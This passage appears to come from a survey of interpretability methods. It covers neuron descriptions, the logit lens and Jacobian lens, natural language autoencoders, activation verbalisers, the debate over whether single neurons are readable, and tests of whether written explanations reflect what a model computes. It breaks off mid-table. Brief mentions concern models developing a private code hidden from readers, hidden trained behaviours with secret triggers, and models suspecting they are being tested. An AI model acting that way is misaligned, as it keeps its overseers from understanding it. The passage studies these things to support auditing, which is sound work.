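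Paulo and colleagues also varied which excerpts the describing model received. Descriptions based only on the excerpts with the strongest activations were concise and good at ruling out irrelevant passages, but they often failed to cover weaker activations. Excerpts from the whole range gave better coverage but sometimes produced descriptions too vague to be useful. For example, the Golden Gate Bridge feature also activates weakly on other bridges and tourist attractions, so one short label may not be able to cover all its activations and still rule out irrelevant passages.

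### Describing what a unit does to the output

All of these descriptions concern the text that activates a unit. OpenAI gave the example of a neuron that fires on full stops, which might make the model start the next word with a capital letter or might help it count sentences. A description of the neuron's inputs would be the same in both cases.

Gur-Arieh, Mayan and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions*, therefore described units by their effects. One of their methods takes a unit's output direction v and multiplies it by W, the matrix that normally produces the model's final token scores:

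token scores = W × norm(v)

Here norm is the rescaling step that the model applies before computing its final scores. Geva and colleagues had used nearly the same calculation to find a neuron's highest-scoring token. Gur-Arieh and colleagues had GPT-4o mini write a description from the 50 highest-scoring and 50 lowest-scoring tokens. Their other method amplifies the unit while the model processes 32 random passages, then gives GPT-4o mini the tokens whose scores changed most. Neither method requires searching millions of passages for the strongest activations.

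Each description went through two tests. For the input test, another model wrote five sentences that should activate the unit and five that should not, and the description passed if the unit's average activation was higher on the first five. For the output test, the model generated text with the unit amplified, then with each of two random units amplified instead. A language model had to pick which of the three texts matched the description, so guessing would succeed a third of the time.

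Descriptions based on inputs usually did better on the input test, and those based on effects did better on the output test, sometimes by 15 to 30 percentage points. Descriptions that combined both kinds of information usually did best on both. For example, one feature responds to competitive business and finance, but amplifying it makes words about war more likely. Together, the two descriptions suggest expressions like "trade war" and "bidding war", which neither would suggest alone.

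Gur-Arieh and colleagues compared input-based and output-based descriptions of 100 features, using only descriptions that had passed both tests. The two descriptions were similar in 41% of cases and described different aspects that made sense together in 23%. The output-based description was more general in another 23%, and the two had no clear connection in the remaining 13%.

A "dead" feature never activates on any text in a large collection, so there are no activating excerpts from which to describe it. Gur-Arieh and colleagues also constructed new inputs for such features, using the tokens that each feature promotes or suppresses. In the language model Gemma-2 2B, these inputs activated 62% of the supposedly dead features they tried in the residual stream, but only 9% of those in the feed-forward layers. Most of the features that activated needed only a single well-chosen token after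 the start-of-text marker. A feature can therefore seem dead just because the collection lacks the right text.

A description passes the input test if it leads to a higher average, however small the difference, and Gur-Arieh and colleagues call the output test fairly noisy. Descriptions built from tokens can't easily express a pattern such as "the third position in the text".

Paulo and colleagues developed another output test, which doesn't ask a model to choose between texts. It measures how much easier it becomes to predict the description after reading text generated with the unit amplified:

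intervention score = average of [log p(description | altered text) − log p(description | ordinary text)]

If reading the altered text raises the description's probability from 0.001 to 0.01, the intervention score for that text is ln 10 ≈ 2.3. A strong enough intervention can make a model repeat one word, which is easy to describe, so scores were compared only between interventions that changed the model's predictions by the same amount. One feature in Gemma 2 9B made the model generate words about reputation but had no simple description in terms of its inputs. Across the features tested, fuzzing and intervention scores had a slight negative correlation. A unit with a poor description of its inputs may therefore still be explainable by its effect on the model's output.

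### Reading one activation

A description of a neuron summarises its behaviour over many texts. We can't learn directly from it what the model represents at the word "is" in "The capital city of France is", where thousands of neurons may be active at once.

In 2020, a blogger known as nostalgebraist introduced the logit lens, an early way to see what a model would predict partway through its layers. It takes the residual-stream vector from a middle layer, skips the remaining layers, and applies the model's final matrix and softmax. Suppose the vector is (2, 1) and the matrix has the row (1, 1) for "Paris" and (1, −1) for "Rome". Leaving out the rescaling, the scores are 3 and 1, which softmax turns into probabilities of 88% and 12%. If "Paris" has the highest probability at layer 20 of 40, the model seems to have the answer halfway through.

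The logit lens needs no training data, but, like Geva and colleagues' calculation, it assumes that all layers use the same coordinates. Tuned versions learn a correction for each layer. With or without this correction, the result is a list of tokens. We can't tell from a list containing "France", "city" and "question" whether the model is answering a question about a French city or planning to ask one. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) points out that sparse autoencoders have a similar limitation, because they can describe an activation only as a weighted sum of entries from a fixed dictionary.

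Patchscopes and SelfIE, two methods from 2024, have the model itself describe its activations in whole phrases. A researcher gives the model a prompt with a placeholder, such as "Describe the meaning of X", and replaces the model's internal vector at the position of X with the activation to be explained. The model then continues the text. These methods need no labelled examples and no training. However, the model wasn't trained to describe activations this way, so a poor answer might mean only that it couldn't interpret the inserted vector.

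LatentQA trains a model to answer questions about a language model's activations. Its training examples come from conversations with a known property, such as one where the assistant was instructed to construct a paradox about quantum mechanics. The researchers record activations from the conversation and write questions that they can answer from the instruction. The model learns to answer these questions from the activations, without access to the conversation. Activation Oracles, introduced in 2025, use the same kind of training but add other tasks, including reconstructing the text around an activation. The correct answer for that task is the text itself, so it needs no new labels.

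These methods let a researcher ask about anything, such as what language a text is in or whether the model suspects it is being tested. Their main weakness is that they depend on supervised training. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues argue that researchers can write training questions only where they already know what the activations contain, while the most interesting questions are about things nobody knows. For those questions, users have to hope that the training carries over. The wording of a question can also suggest an answer. When Fraser-Taliente and colleagues trained such question-answering models, simple rewording changed the models' evaluation scores by up to about 10%.

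### Natural language autoencoders

Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders*, published in May 2026, presents a method for describing activations that needs no questions or answers about them. The reasoning is that nobody can check a description directly, because nobody knows what the activation encodes. But if a second model can rebuild the activation from the description alone, the description must contain much of the same information.

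A natural language autoencoder has two parts, both made from copies of the model under study. The verbaliser receives an activation h in place of one token's embedding in a fixed prompt, and writes a description z of up to about 500 tokens. The reconstructor reads only z and outputs a vector ĥ. It uses only the model's layers up to the one h came from, followed by a learned linear map. The original model stays frozen, and each autoencoder works for one layer of that model, usually past the middle.

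The two parts train together to minimise the average reconstruction error:

loss = average of (length of h − ĥ)²

This resembles the reconstruction term for a sparse autoencoder, but the activation has to pass through written text instead of a short list of active features. Researchers measure success by the fraction of variance explained:

FVE = 1 − loss ÷ average of (length of h − mean activation)²

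A fraction of variance explained (FVE) of 0 means the reconstruction is no better than always guessing the mean activation, and an FVE of 1 means it is perfect. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues first scale all activations to length 1. If the reconstruction also has length 1, the squared error is 2 × (1 − cosine similarity). If activations lie at an average squared distance of 0.5 from their mean, reconstructions with a cosine similarity of 0.9 have an error of 0.2 and an FVE of 1 − 0.2 ÷ 0.5 = 0.6. Raising the similarity to 0.95 raises the FVE to 0.8.

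The reconstructor can learn by ordinary training because its error changes smoothly with its weights. The verbaliser chooses whole tokens, such as "rabbit" or "mouse", with no intermediate steps between them, so the researchers trained it with reinforcement learning, giving a higher reward for a lower reconstruction error. In the version for open-weight models, the verbaliser writes several descriptions of the same activation, and training makes descriptions with below-average errors more likely. If the errors are 0.3, 0.3, 0.3 and 0.1, the average is 0.25, so the fourth description becomes more likely and the others less likely.

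The loss does not require the text to be readable, so the two models could develop a private code. This is a real risk, since in early experiments that began with plain copies of the model, some runs produced garbled text even as the FVE increased. The verbaliser could also copy the original passage. It cannot copy all of a passage that is longer than the description, but it does sometimes quote parts.

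The solution was a warm start on summaries written by Claude Opus 4.5, which received passages cut off at random points and described the features that a language model would probably use to predict the next words. The verbaliser learned to produce these summaries from the activation at the cut-off point, and the reconstructor learned to produce the activation from the summary. This gave an FVE of about 0.3 to 0.4. Reinforcement learning then raised it to between 0.6 and 0.8, and each doubling of the training steps added roughly the same amount. A penalty on drifting too far from ordinary language helped keep the text readable. Rewording the descriptions or translating them into French reduced the FVE only slightly, which is evidence that the verbaliser and reconstructor were not relying on a private code.

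The method therefore still involves some supervision. The summaries are another model's guesses about what an activation might contain, and Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge that the summaries introduce unknown biases. The verbaliser keeps their style of short paragraphs under topic headings throughout training. Much of the useful content may also come from this first stage. On a test of whether descriptions of Claude Opus 4.6's activations contained the information needed to classify the text, accuracy rose only from 83% to 86% during reinforcement learning, and the writing got worse.

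An FVE of 0.8 also leaves a fifth of the variance unexplained, and it's impossible to tell from the figure whether the missing part was important, as with sparse autoencoders. The approach also takes a lot of computing power. For Gemma-3-27B, reinforcement learning took a day and a half on 16 high-end GPUs to raise the FVE from 0.38 to 0.71. Since the verbaliser writes hundreds of tokens about each activation, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues consider it impractical to describe every token in a text longer than about 10,000 tokens.

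The verbaliser's advantage over question answering is that the researcher doesn't need to know what to ask. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes replied in Russian to English prompts. The verbaliser's descriptions mentioned Russian long before the reply began, although nobody had asked about languages. Asking directly whether the user was Russian could have prompted a plausible guess. Anthropic has since used the method to audit models before release.

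The main argument against using a verbaliser to explain activations is that the verbaliser is itself a large language model. A probe or a sparse autoencoder does a simple calculation on the activation, while a verbaliser can make further inferences and include them in its description. Researchers can't trace a sentence back to the part of the activation that produced it, and some of the sentences are false. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also suspect that a model may be unable to put some of the information in activations into words, such as the secret trigger for a hidden behaviour it was trained to have.

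### Editing a description to change a rhyme

The reconstructor turns text into activations, so researchers can also use it to intervene on the model. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tried this with a couplet whose first line ends "had to grab it". Claude Opus 4.6 normally completed the couplet with "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". At the line break, before the model wrote the second line, the verbaliser's description mentioned a rabbit.

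To test whether the model was using this plan, they edited the description, changing "rabbit" to "mouse", "habit" to "house" and "carrots" to "cheese". The reconstructor converted the original and edited descriptions into two vectors. The difference between them, Δ, should represent the change from rabbit to mouse. They added it to the model's real activation at the line break:

new h = h + α × (length of h) × Δ ÷ (length of Δ)

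The number α sets the strength of the change. When α was 0.5 or more, the model stopped ending the line with "rabbit", and "mouse" and "house" became the most common endings. One result was "His hunger was like a ferocious mouse". Taking the difference helps because errors the reconstructor makes on both descriptions tend to cancel out.

The procedure worked only about half the time, and some completions were odd, such as "that of a mouse in a house of a cat". Replacing the activation outright with one reconstructed from the edited text had no effect on Opus 4.6, but it worked on the older Claude Haiku 3.5 at the layer where earlier research had located the plan. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues suggest that in Opus 4.6 the plan may matter more at another layer or be spread over several tokens.

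The successes may also have a simpler explanation. The edited description contained the word "mouse", so Δ might just make that word more likely everywhere, whether or not the model had a plan. A second experiment avoids this problem. The prompt asked for a random odd number, but the instructions included a formula that rewarded even ones, and the model usually gave an even number. The researchers changed "reward" to "penalty" in the description of one token from the formula and steered with the difference. The model then gave odd numbers more often than when they steered with a random vector. The edit had not mentioned odd numbers as the desired answer, so it seems to have changed how the model represented the reward. However, the model's behaviour on this prompt depended on small details of the setup.

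### Reusing a verbaliser on other models

Developers often release many versions of the same model, and training a new verbaliser for each would be expensive. In *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders*, Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues (2026) applied Anthropic's published autoencoders for four open-weight models to lightly retrained versions of those models. Reconstruction was nearly as good as before for all but the largest model, where it was noticeably worse.

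They also wanted to describe the difference between a retrained model's activation and the original's, a kind of vector that was not in the verbaliser's training data. They first tested whether it could handle arithmetic on activations, using word analogies such as king − man + woman, where the answer should be "queen". At the position of the word itself, between 80 and 87% of descriptions contained the right answer, depending on the model, and the subtracted word almost never appeared. The combined vector still produced the answer 77 to 82% of the time when the description of the added word alone never mentioned it, so the results did not come only from associations such as "woman" suggesting "queen". The verbaliser therefore responds to the structure of the vector as well as to familiar examples.

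*Universal Activation Verbalizer* (2026) uses one model to describe activations from a different family of models. The two models' vectors have different lengths and coordinates, so a small network called an adapter translates each activation into a series of vectors that the describing model can process like tokens. The adapter first learns to make the describing model reproduce the text that led to the activation. Then the adapter and the describing model both learn to answer questions about that text. To explain another model, researchers can train a new adapter and leave the describing model unchanged. The describing model can also be smaller than the one it explains. Using a 4-billion-parameter model to describe a 12-billion-parameter one cut training time by more than half.

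The table compares how well several methods answer questions about the text that produced activations in Qwen3-4B. Higher scores mean the answers are closer in meaning to the correct ones.

| Method | Training | Questions about facts | Questions about the gist | All questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Universal Activation Verbalizer*, trained on Qwen3-4B | adapter and describing model | 0.374 | 0.323 | 0.344 |
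| *Universal Activation Verbalizer*, transferred from Llama | new adapter only | 0.372 | 0.326 | 0.347 |
| LatentQA | questions and answers | 0.349 | 0.309 | 0.327 |
| Activation Oracle | questions, answers and text reconstruction | 0.158 | 0.270 | 0.234 |
| Patchscopes | none | −0.340 | −0.077 | −0.190 |
| SelfIE | none | −0.343 | −0.087 | −0.199 |

Transfer from Llama didn't reduce accuracy, which suggests that much of the skill of describing activations doesn't depend on the model that produced them. The gap between trained and untrained methods is far larger than the gaps among the trained ones, except for the Activation Oracle's weak result on facts. However, the test consists of questions, which favours methods trained on questions. The activations also came from the first few layers, so the scores mostly measure how well each method recovers the input text and provide little evidence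 about conclusions the model reaches in later layers.

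## Whether single neurons are readable after all

Sparse autoencoders, transcoders and verbalisers are all ways around the same supposed problem, that a single neuron means too many things to be a useful unit. As late as October 2026, *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) reported a consensus in the field that interpretation has to move beyond the neuron. That same month Cammarata, who had started OpenAI's neuron-description project and now works at the AI company Goodfire, argued in an essay that the field had been wrong to abandon neurons. By the end of November, three groups had published measurements relevant to this claim.

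### What each view predicts

If superposition explains mixed neurons, features that share a neuron only have to be unlikely to occur together. Korean text might be combined with academic citations or with almost anything else. Cammarata argues that the network could therefore have combined its features in many almost equally good ways, so a researcher learns almost nothing from seeing which ones share a neuron.

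His alternative, "recursive generalization", is that a neuron starts by detecting one thing and then comes to detect related things. One neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and later "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Someone who saw only the final neuron might call it a mixture, although each new pattern was related to the one before it.

The two accounts lead to different predictions about networks that are too small for their task. The neurons of such a network should combine unrelated things if superposition dominates, but should cover broader categories if Cammarata is right, with one neuron for all cars where a larger network has separate neurons for different kinds. The predictions should also differ for two networks trained from different random starting weights. These networks should group things differently if the groupings are arbitrary, and similarly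 if neurons expand to cover related things.

### The old image classifier

A well-known neuron in Inception v1 responds to both cat faces and car fronts, and researchers had considered whether these share some property, such as sleekness. *What are polysemantic neurons* explains that images generated to activate a sleekness detector should include snakes or ferrets, but this neuron responded only to cats and cars. Cammarata now thinks it detects a V shape common to both, according to the news report *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* (2026). The older check ruled out sleekness but not every shared property. However, a V-shape detector should also respond to similar shapes on other objects, so the finding that only cats and cars activate the neuron is some evidence against Cammarata's view.

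Cammarata and Chris Olah had also found a circuit in which a car detector seemed to spread into a set of unrelated dog neurons. They thought this was a way to store the car feature so that later neurons could recover it. Cammarata now says that no later neuron uses that combination, and that to his knowledge nobody has published a second circuit with the same structure.

His strongest evidence from images comes from the classifier's last layer, where the original study found almost no interpretable neurons. After he made ordinary improvements to the architecture, keeping the model size and training data the same, he judged 99 to 100% of the neurons in that layer easy to interpret. He then trained versions across a 300-fold range of sizes. The smaller ones had coarser neurons, as his account predicts, and all were broadly legible. However, these are his own judgements, and he describes the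 work as an informal essay and a working hypothesis.

*Neuron-Based Explanations of Neural Networks Sacrifice Completeness and Interpretability* reached the opposite conclusion about AlexNet, another early image classifier. Principal components, the directions along which activations vary most, gave more complete and more understandable explanations than neurons. Cammarata could accept this result, since he blames old architectures for unreadable neurons, but then the evidence that neurons are readable has to come from newer networks.

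### Circuits made of neurons

The first of the recent language-model results doesn't depend on anyone's reading of a neuron. Arora and colleagues, at the research group Transluce and Stanford University, wanted to know how many neurons Llama 3.1 8B needs for subject-verb agreement, the task that Lakretz and colleagues had studied in LSTMs. Using 300 pairs of sentence openings such as "The parents" and "The parent", they estimated how much each neuron contributed to the model's preference for "are" over "is". They kept the neurons with the largest contributions, set all the others to their average activations, and calculated:

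faithfulness = (preference with only the circuit − preference with no circuit) ÷ (preference in the full model − preference with no circuit)

"No circuit" means that every neuron is set to its average value. If the preference is 4.0 in the full model, 0.5 with no circuit and 3.65 with the circuit, faithfulness is (3.65 − 0.5) ÷ (4.0 − 0.5) = 0.9. Arora and colleagues also did the reverse, setting only the circuit's neurons to their averages, which should destroy the preference. A circuit of about 200 neurons, out of more than 450,000, came close to a perfect result on both tests.

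Sparse autoencoder features did no better at that size. Earlier comparisons had favoured these features partly because researchers had treated the outputs of feed-forward layers as "neurons", and the axes of those outputs are largely arbitrary. Switching to the units inside the layer made the circuits about 100 times smaller. A more accurate way of estimating contributions closed the remaining gap with the features, and it needs one backward calculation instead of ten. Neurons also leave no reconstruction error, since they are part of the model.

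But the count of 200 includes only the neurons that carry the difference between singular and plural. The rest of the network, fixed at its average, still supplies whatever the test sentences have in common. A neuron can also matter to verb agreement without having a meaning that anyone could put into words.

To study what neurons mean, Arora and colleagues traced how the chat version of the model finds the capital of the state containing Dallas. Their program picked out 257 neurons, all of which already had automated descriptions in Choi and colleagues' database. The researchers chose 23 of these with particularly meaningful descriptions and sorted them into six groups, including "Texas", "say a capital" and "say Austin". Suppressing the "Texas" group made the model name the capitals of other states. Changing the strength of any group except "state" altered the model's top prediction.

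Changing the activation of a single "say a capital" neuron had a surprisingly large effect. In most of 50 questions about state capitals, it switched the top answer from the capital to the state, such as from "Austin" to "Texas". This is good evidence that some neurons have readable roles, but it doesn't show that typical neurons do, because the researchers chose the clearest ones and left out the other 234. They also concede that a reasonably complete circuit still has too many neurons for a person to interpret easily.

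### Counting a neuron's jobs

Cammarata's most quoted number is an estimate for typical neurons that treats each neuron's positive and negative poles separately. In preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B, about 90% of poles had one main function, often with small related offshoots. About 7% had two related functions, and he and his colleagues did not yet understand the remaining 2 to 4%. His 2023 OpenAI project had found only about 1.7% of GPT-2 XL's neurons interpretable by its most generous measure.

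The two figures measure different things, and Cammarata acknowledges that the new one depends on what the auditor counts as a separate job. One neuron fires most strongly on the *Titanic*, and more weakly on other voyages and on steam engines. An auditor who counts the weak activations will find more jobs. A tool reported unrelated jobs for this neuron, but often the neuron was detecting that the next word would be "boat". The tool missed this because it looked only at earlier words. An auditor could also count the same idiom in two languages as one job or two. When Cammarata considered only strong activations, in small samples, about 97% of the neurons were not arbitrary mixtures.

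Tigges and colleagues, also at Goodfire, replace the auditor's impression with a more explicit procedure. They trace which earlier neurons drive each firing and how later neurons use it, and group firings with similar connections into "modes". One neuron, for example, has a Colorado mode and a rare tornado mode. Most neurons had a single mode, or one whose effects far outweighed the others'. This method improves on sorting texts by topic, because two texts can look unrelated to a person and still lead to the same computation. It also changes what "one job" means, since a neuron that earlier researchers called polysemantic, judging by the texts that activate it, may have only one mode.

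### Weak activations and the size of the model

If neurons were readable only when they fired strongly, and a model's output depended heavily on weak activations, describing the strong ones would explain little. Tigges and colleagues therefore removed the weak activations from Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model. Such a model divides each feed-forward layer into many small networks, called experts, and uses a router to send each token to a few of them. The chosen experts together have 4,096 neurons per layer. For every token, they kept the 320 strongest activations in each layer and set the other 92.2% to zero, which raised the model's prediction loss by 2.9%.

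That would raise a loss of 2.0 to 2.058 and lower the typical probability of the correct token from 13.5% to 12.8%. The damage is small on average, but an average over ordinary text can hide larger damage to a few difficult predictions. A different set of neurons is kept at each token, so the result doesn't mean that 92% of them are useless.

AI agents then ran experiments on individual neurons and wrote descriptions, which Tigges and colleagues tested in three ways. Given a neuron's description, a judge model could tell passages that activate the neuron from random passages with 95% accuracy. The researchers also switched the neuron off and substituted activations predicted from its description, which repaired 73% of the repairable damage in the strong range. Finally, models could use the descriptions to write text that activated neurons more strongly than anything in a collection of 10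 billion tokens.

The 73% figure is the most informative, because it connects a description to the model's output. The 95% figure comes from an easier test. Random passages rarely mention anything close to Colorado, so a judge could succeed with a description as broad as "places in the American West".

inneratom-ai put the sparsity result to a broader test, with 23 open models of 270 million to 35 billion parameters. Seventeen of these were dense, meaning that every token passes through all the neurons. The researchers allowed the same 2.9% rise in loss and looked for the smallest number of neurons that would stay within it. In all four dense families, larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons. In Gemma 3, the share fell from 37.9 to 21.5%. But the total number of neurons grew 36-fold, so the number needed for each token still rose about twentyfold.

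| Dense family | Model sizes | Neurons needed per token | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270M to 27B | 14,000 to 286,000 | 20.5× |
| Qwen3 | 0.6B to 14B | 31,000 to 187,000 | 6.1× |
| OLMo | 1B to 7B | 45,000 to 105,000 | 2.3× |
| Granite | 2B to 8B | 121,000 to 170,000 | 1.4× |

Reading 286,000 neurons at one second each would take 79 hours for a single token. That is a serious obstacle to reading a whole model, but it is not evidence that the neurons are mixtures. Cammarata expects larger networks to have more specialised neurons, and having more clean neurons would produce the same table. The contrast with the 200 neurons for verb agreement is also weaker than it looks, because the 200 cover a single grammatical distinction, with the other neurons set to their averages, while the 286,000 cover everything the model needs to predict ordinary text, with the other neurons set to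 zero.

A more direct criticism concerns the shared expert in Goodfire's own model, which processes every token alongside the experts that the router chooses. Tigges and colleagues left this expert untouched. inneratom-ai report that, once it is included, Tigges and colleagues' rule keeps about 18% of the active neurons. This fits a shared expert of 512 neurons per layer, since (320 + 512) ÷ (4,096 + 512) ≈ 0.18. When inneratom-ai ranked all the neurons together, the model needed 12% to stay within the limit, which is still sparse but less so than the published 7.8%.

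Single neurons may also be unusually readable in mixture-of-experts models. Herbst, Lee and Wermter (2026), in *The Expert Strikes Back*, compared these models with dense ones using probes restricted to a few neurons. Expert neurons were consistently less polysemantic, and the gap grew as the router used a smaller part of the layer. This is in tension with Cammarata's impression that the two types are roughly similar.

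Part of the difference may come from the router. If it sends mostly legal text to one expert, every neuron in that expert will seem to specialise in law. In two mixture-of-experts models, inneratom-ai grouped the same tokens with an ordinary clustering program instead of the router, and the neurons looked almost as selective. inneratom-ai has not run this check on Goodfire's model, where the choice of expert depends much less on the current token.

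### What neurons write

All this evidence about jobs relies heavily on what makes a neuron fire. Shone and Dunlap, working in a fellowship programme at Anthropic, studied a neuron's output instead. In their companion post, *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (2026), they call a neuron a "context-gated steering vector", since only the strength of its fixed output vector depends on the text. To translate output vectors into words, they used the Jacobian lens, or J-lens, which Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues introduced in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (2026).

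Whereas the logit lens skips the later layers, the J-lens first estimates what they do to a vector:

1. For one token in a text, a program calculates how a tiny change in each number of the residual stream at the chosen layer would change each number at the final layer. These rates form a grid called a Jacobian matrix.
2. The program averages such grids over many tokens and texts. The average, J, describes the layer's typical influence on the end of the computation.
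3. To read a vector v, it multiplies by J and then by the final matrix W.

token scores = W × J × v

Suppose v is (1, −1), and W has the row (1, 1) for "Paris" and (1, −1) for "Rome". The logit lens gives "Paris" a score of 0 and "Rome" a score of 2, so v seems to promote "Rome". If the later layers typically reverse the sign of the second number, J turns v into (1, 1). "Paris" then scores 2 and "Rome" scores 0, so v promotes "Paris".

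Neuron 2760 in layer 28 of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct mixes computer security with the Bible when judged by its inputs, but its output has one simple meaning. It helps the model produce "John" in answers about both the password-cracking program John the Ripper and the author of the fourth Gospel. The neuron's gate is open only when its activation is negative, so the neuron subtracts its output vector, and subtracting this vector makes "John" more likely. The automated description of when the neuron activates does not mention the name.

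In the cases Shone and Dunlap sampled, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less. They also moved neurons' outputs to other layers and found that an output keeps roughly the same meaning across most of the model, which answers the separate objection that each layer might encode meaning differently. Facts were spread across neurons, so making the model get one wrong usually required changing many of them. But those neurons generally represented concepts related to the fact.

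The 1% figure uses a narrower definition of mixing than the old complaint about polysemantic neurons. A neuron can add only one vector or its reverse, however varied the texts that activate it, and it counts as mixed here only if that vector by itself pushes towards two unrelated concepts. The "John" neuron's output vector is the same for the Gospel and the password cracker, so it doesn't show which of them made the neuron fire. The output vector is the right thing to read when predicting how a neuron affects the answer, but the inputs matter more when using the neuron to detect a topic.

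The J-lens can also miss some of what neurons do. It finds representations that the model could readily put into words, which Gurnee and colleagues describe as sitting on top of a much larger volume of automatic processing. A neuron might mix two automatic functions, such as counting tokens and tracking grammar, without promoting any recognisable word. J is also an average, and Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, found that some tokens corrupt it with very noisy values. Their improved version sorts activations into clusters, fits a Jacobian to each, and mostly discards the clusters that give poor results.

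### What would settle it

Several researchers were unimpressed by Cammarata's essay. *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post* reports that Chris Potts of Stanford considered it little more than a hunch, while Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind found the work interesting but not a significant change. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center estimated that people understand less than 0.01% of the best models. They responded before the November measurements, which make "hunch" too harsh a description of the case for neurons now. Hilton's objection holds up better, because a researcher could know the main function of 90% of a model's neurons and still be unable to explain how the model plans a long piece of code. Cammarata accepts that it is an open question how much combinations of neurons matter.

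The choice of text could also matter. In *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, testingthewaters (2026) argues that an explanation is valuable when it predicts behaviour in unfamiliar situations. The post suggests trying Goodfire's methods on nonsense, on prompts designed to defeat safety training, and on invented patterns that the model has to learn from the prompt. This is reasonable, since Bolukbasi and colleagues had already seen the apparent theme of a BERT neuron change from one collection of texts to another.

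The two sides agree on more than their titles suggest. Tigges and colleagues accept that some neurons are genuinely polysemantic, and inneratom-ai credit Transluce with showing that circuits of neurons can be sparse and faithful. Part of the remaining disagreement is about definitions. The forum post *Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* distinguishes polysemanticity from superposition, which is only one possible cause of it. The distinction matters because the residual stream has far fewer dimensions than the number of neurons writing to it. Even if every neuron had a single meaning, their output vectors would have to overlap in the stream. Finding such neurons would therefore remove one reason for training sparse autoencoders on feed-forward layers, but it would not show that the residual stream is readable without a dictionary.

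An experiment could test whether the groupings inside neurons are arbitrary. Researchers could take a random sample of neurons with two or more modes, from both dense models and mixtures of experts, and describe each mode separately. They would then show judges pairs of descriptions, some from the same neuron and some from different neurons in the same layer, without revealing which were which. If superposition produced the groupings, the judges should do no better than chance at telling them apart. If neurons grow by recursive generalization, the descriptions from the same neuron should look related, as "diy" and "do it yourself" do. The judges should also see pairs made from random directions in the same layer, since people readily find connections between unrelated things.

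Training the same model twice and comparing the neurons would provide a second check that needs no judges. In Bricken and colleagues' one-layer transformer, neurons matched less well between training runs than learned features did, which favours the older view. But that model was tiny, and Cammarata's claim is about modern ones. inneratom-ai have announced a labelling study of his 90% estimate. The study would have to examine whether a neuron's jobs are related, not just how many there are, to also test the claim about arbitrary mixtures.

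## Whether written explanations report what the model computes

A verbaliser is a language model that describes another model's activations in words. Given the activation at "is" in "The capital city of France is", it might write "The answer is Paris." The other model may have computed the answer, so that its activation represents Paris. Or an earlier sentence in the prompt may have mentioned Paris, and the activation may still carry the word although the model isn't using it. Or the activation may represent only "capital" and "France", and the verbaliser may have added "Paris" from its own training.

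The sentence reports the model's computation only if the model itself had computed the answer. Removing Paris from the prompt rules out copying from the input, but the verbaliser could still supply the answer itself, because both models have learned the capital of France. A similar doubt applies to descriptions of neurons, since GPT-4 may describe a theme in a neuron's top-activating examples that has little to do with what the neuron does.

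### Swapping the activations of described neurons

In *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*, Huang, Geiger and colleagues tested 300 of the GPT-4 descriptions of neurons in GPT-2 XL, all with simulation scores of at least 0.8. For each description, GPT-3.5 listed 20 words or phrases that fitted it and put them into sentences. The neurons fired on 64% of these words and phrases (the precision). The researchers also searched a large body of text for words and phrases that activated each neuron, and only 50% of them fitted the description (the recall). A neuron described as responding to days of the week fired on "Wednesday" but not on "Thursday".

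A simulation score can miss such errors because it came from only ten excerpts per neuron, five with strong activations and five chosen at random. For example, a neuron might fire only on "2000" but be described as firing on "the years 2000 and 2001". If 1% of excerpts contain "2001", the chance that at least one of the five random excerpts does is 1 − 0.99⁵, or about 5%. The other 95% of the time, the incorrect description can get a perfect score.

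Huang and colleagues then tested whether the described neurons affect the output. Given "The year after 2023 is", a model should answer 2024. If certain neurons carry the year, replacing their activations with those from "The year after 2000 is" should change the answer to 2001. The researchers built similar tasks for numbers, verbs, time expressions and places, and in each they swapped the activations of the highest-scoring neurons whose descriptions matched the concept. On most tasks this worked no better than swapping random neurons, and it did better than chance only for neurons with descriptions about numbers.

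The swap is a harsh test of a vague description. A neuron that fires equally on every year fits the description "years", but swapping its activation would change nothing because it would be the same in both runs. Still, neurons that the researchers chose by how closely their activations tracked the concept did far better, and in the first layer the top 20% of them accounted for 80% of the effect. The descriptions had therefore missed neurons that could pass the test.

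Some later results are better. Huang and colleagues had found no task on which changing one neuron was enough to change the answer, but Arora and colleagues did so with their "say a capital" neuron. Tigges and colleagues causally tested the descriptions themselves, and their substitution experiment repaired most of the repairable damage. These studies used other models and measures, so we can't tell how far the 2023 figures would rise if someone repeated the original tests.

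### When the two models know different facts

In *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?*, Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues (2026) examined the question-answering tests that earlier researchers had used to evaluate verbalisers. They call information privileged if it is available from a model's internal states but not from its input and output. The test questions were about simple facts, such as a country's currency or an athlete's sport. The researchers compared a verbaliser trained on LatentQA's questions, the untrained method Patchscopes, and the same language model given only the input text and the question. The table gives their average accuracy over six kinds of fact.

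| What answers the question | Llama 3.1 8B | Ministral 8B |
|---|---|---|
| trained verbaliser, from activations | 0.64 | 0.61 |
| Patchscopes, from activations | 0.38 | 0.27 |
| ordinary model, from the text alone | 0.64 | 0.68 |

Patchscopes did badly even though it got many attempts at each question and needed only one correct answer. The tie between the trained verbaliser and the text alone doesn't prove that the verbaliser just recovers the text, but it means a high score on these tests isn't evidence that it does more. Li and colleagues also showed that recovering the text would be enough to get the same score. They trained a separate model to reconstruct the input from Llama's activations and gave the imperfect reconstruction to an ordinary Llama, which also averaged 0.64.

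To separate the sources, they gave the two models different knowledge. They invented people, each with a home country, a favourite food and four other attributes, and trained the target model, but not the verbaliser, on biographies and interviews about them. One version of the data gave people attributes typical for their names, a second shuffled the attributes among the people, and a third used made-up names and attributes. The table shows how often each method gave the right country.

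| Invented people | Text alone | Patchscopes | Trained verbaliser |
|---|---|---|---|
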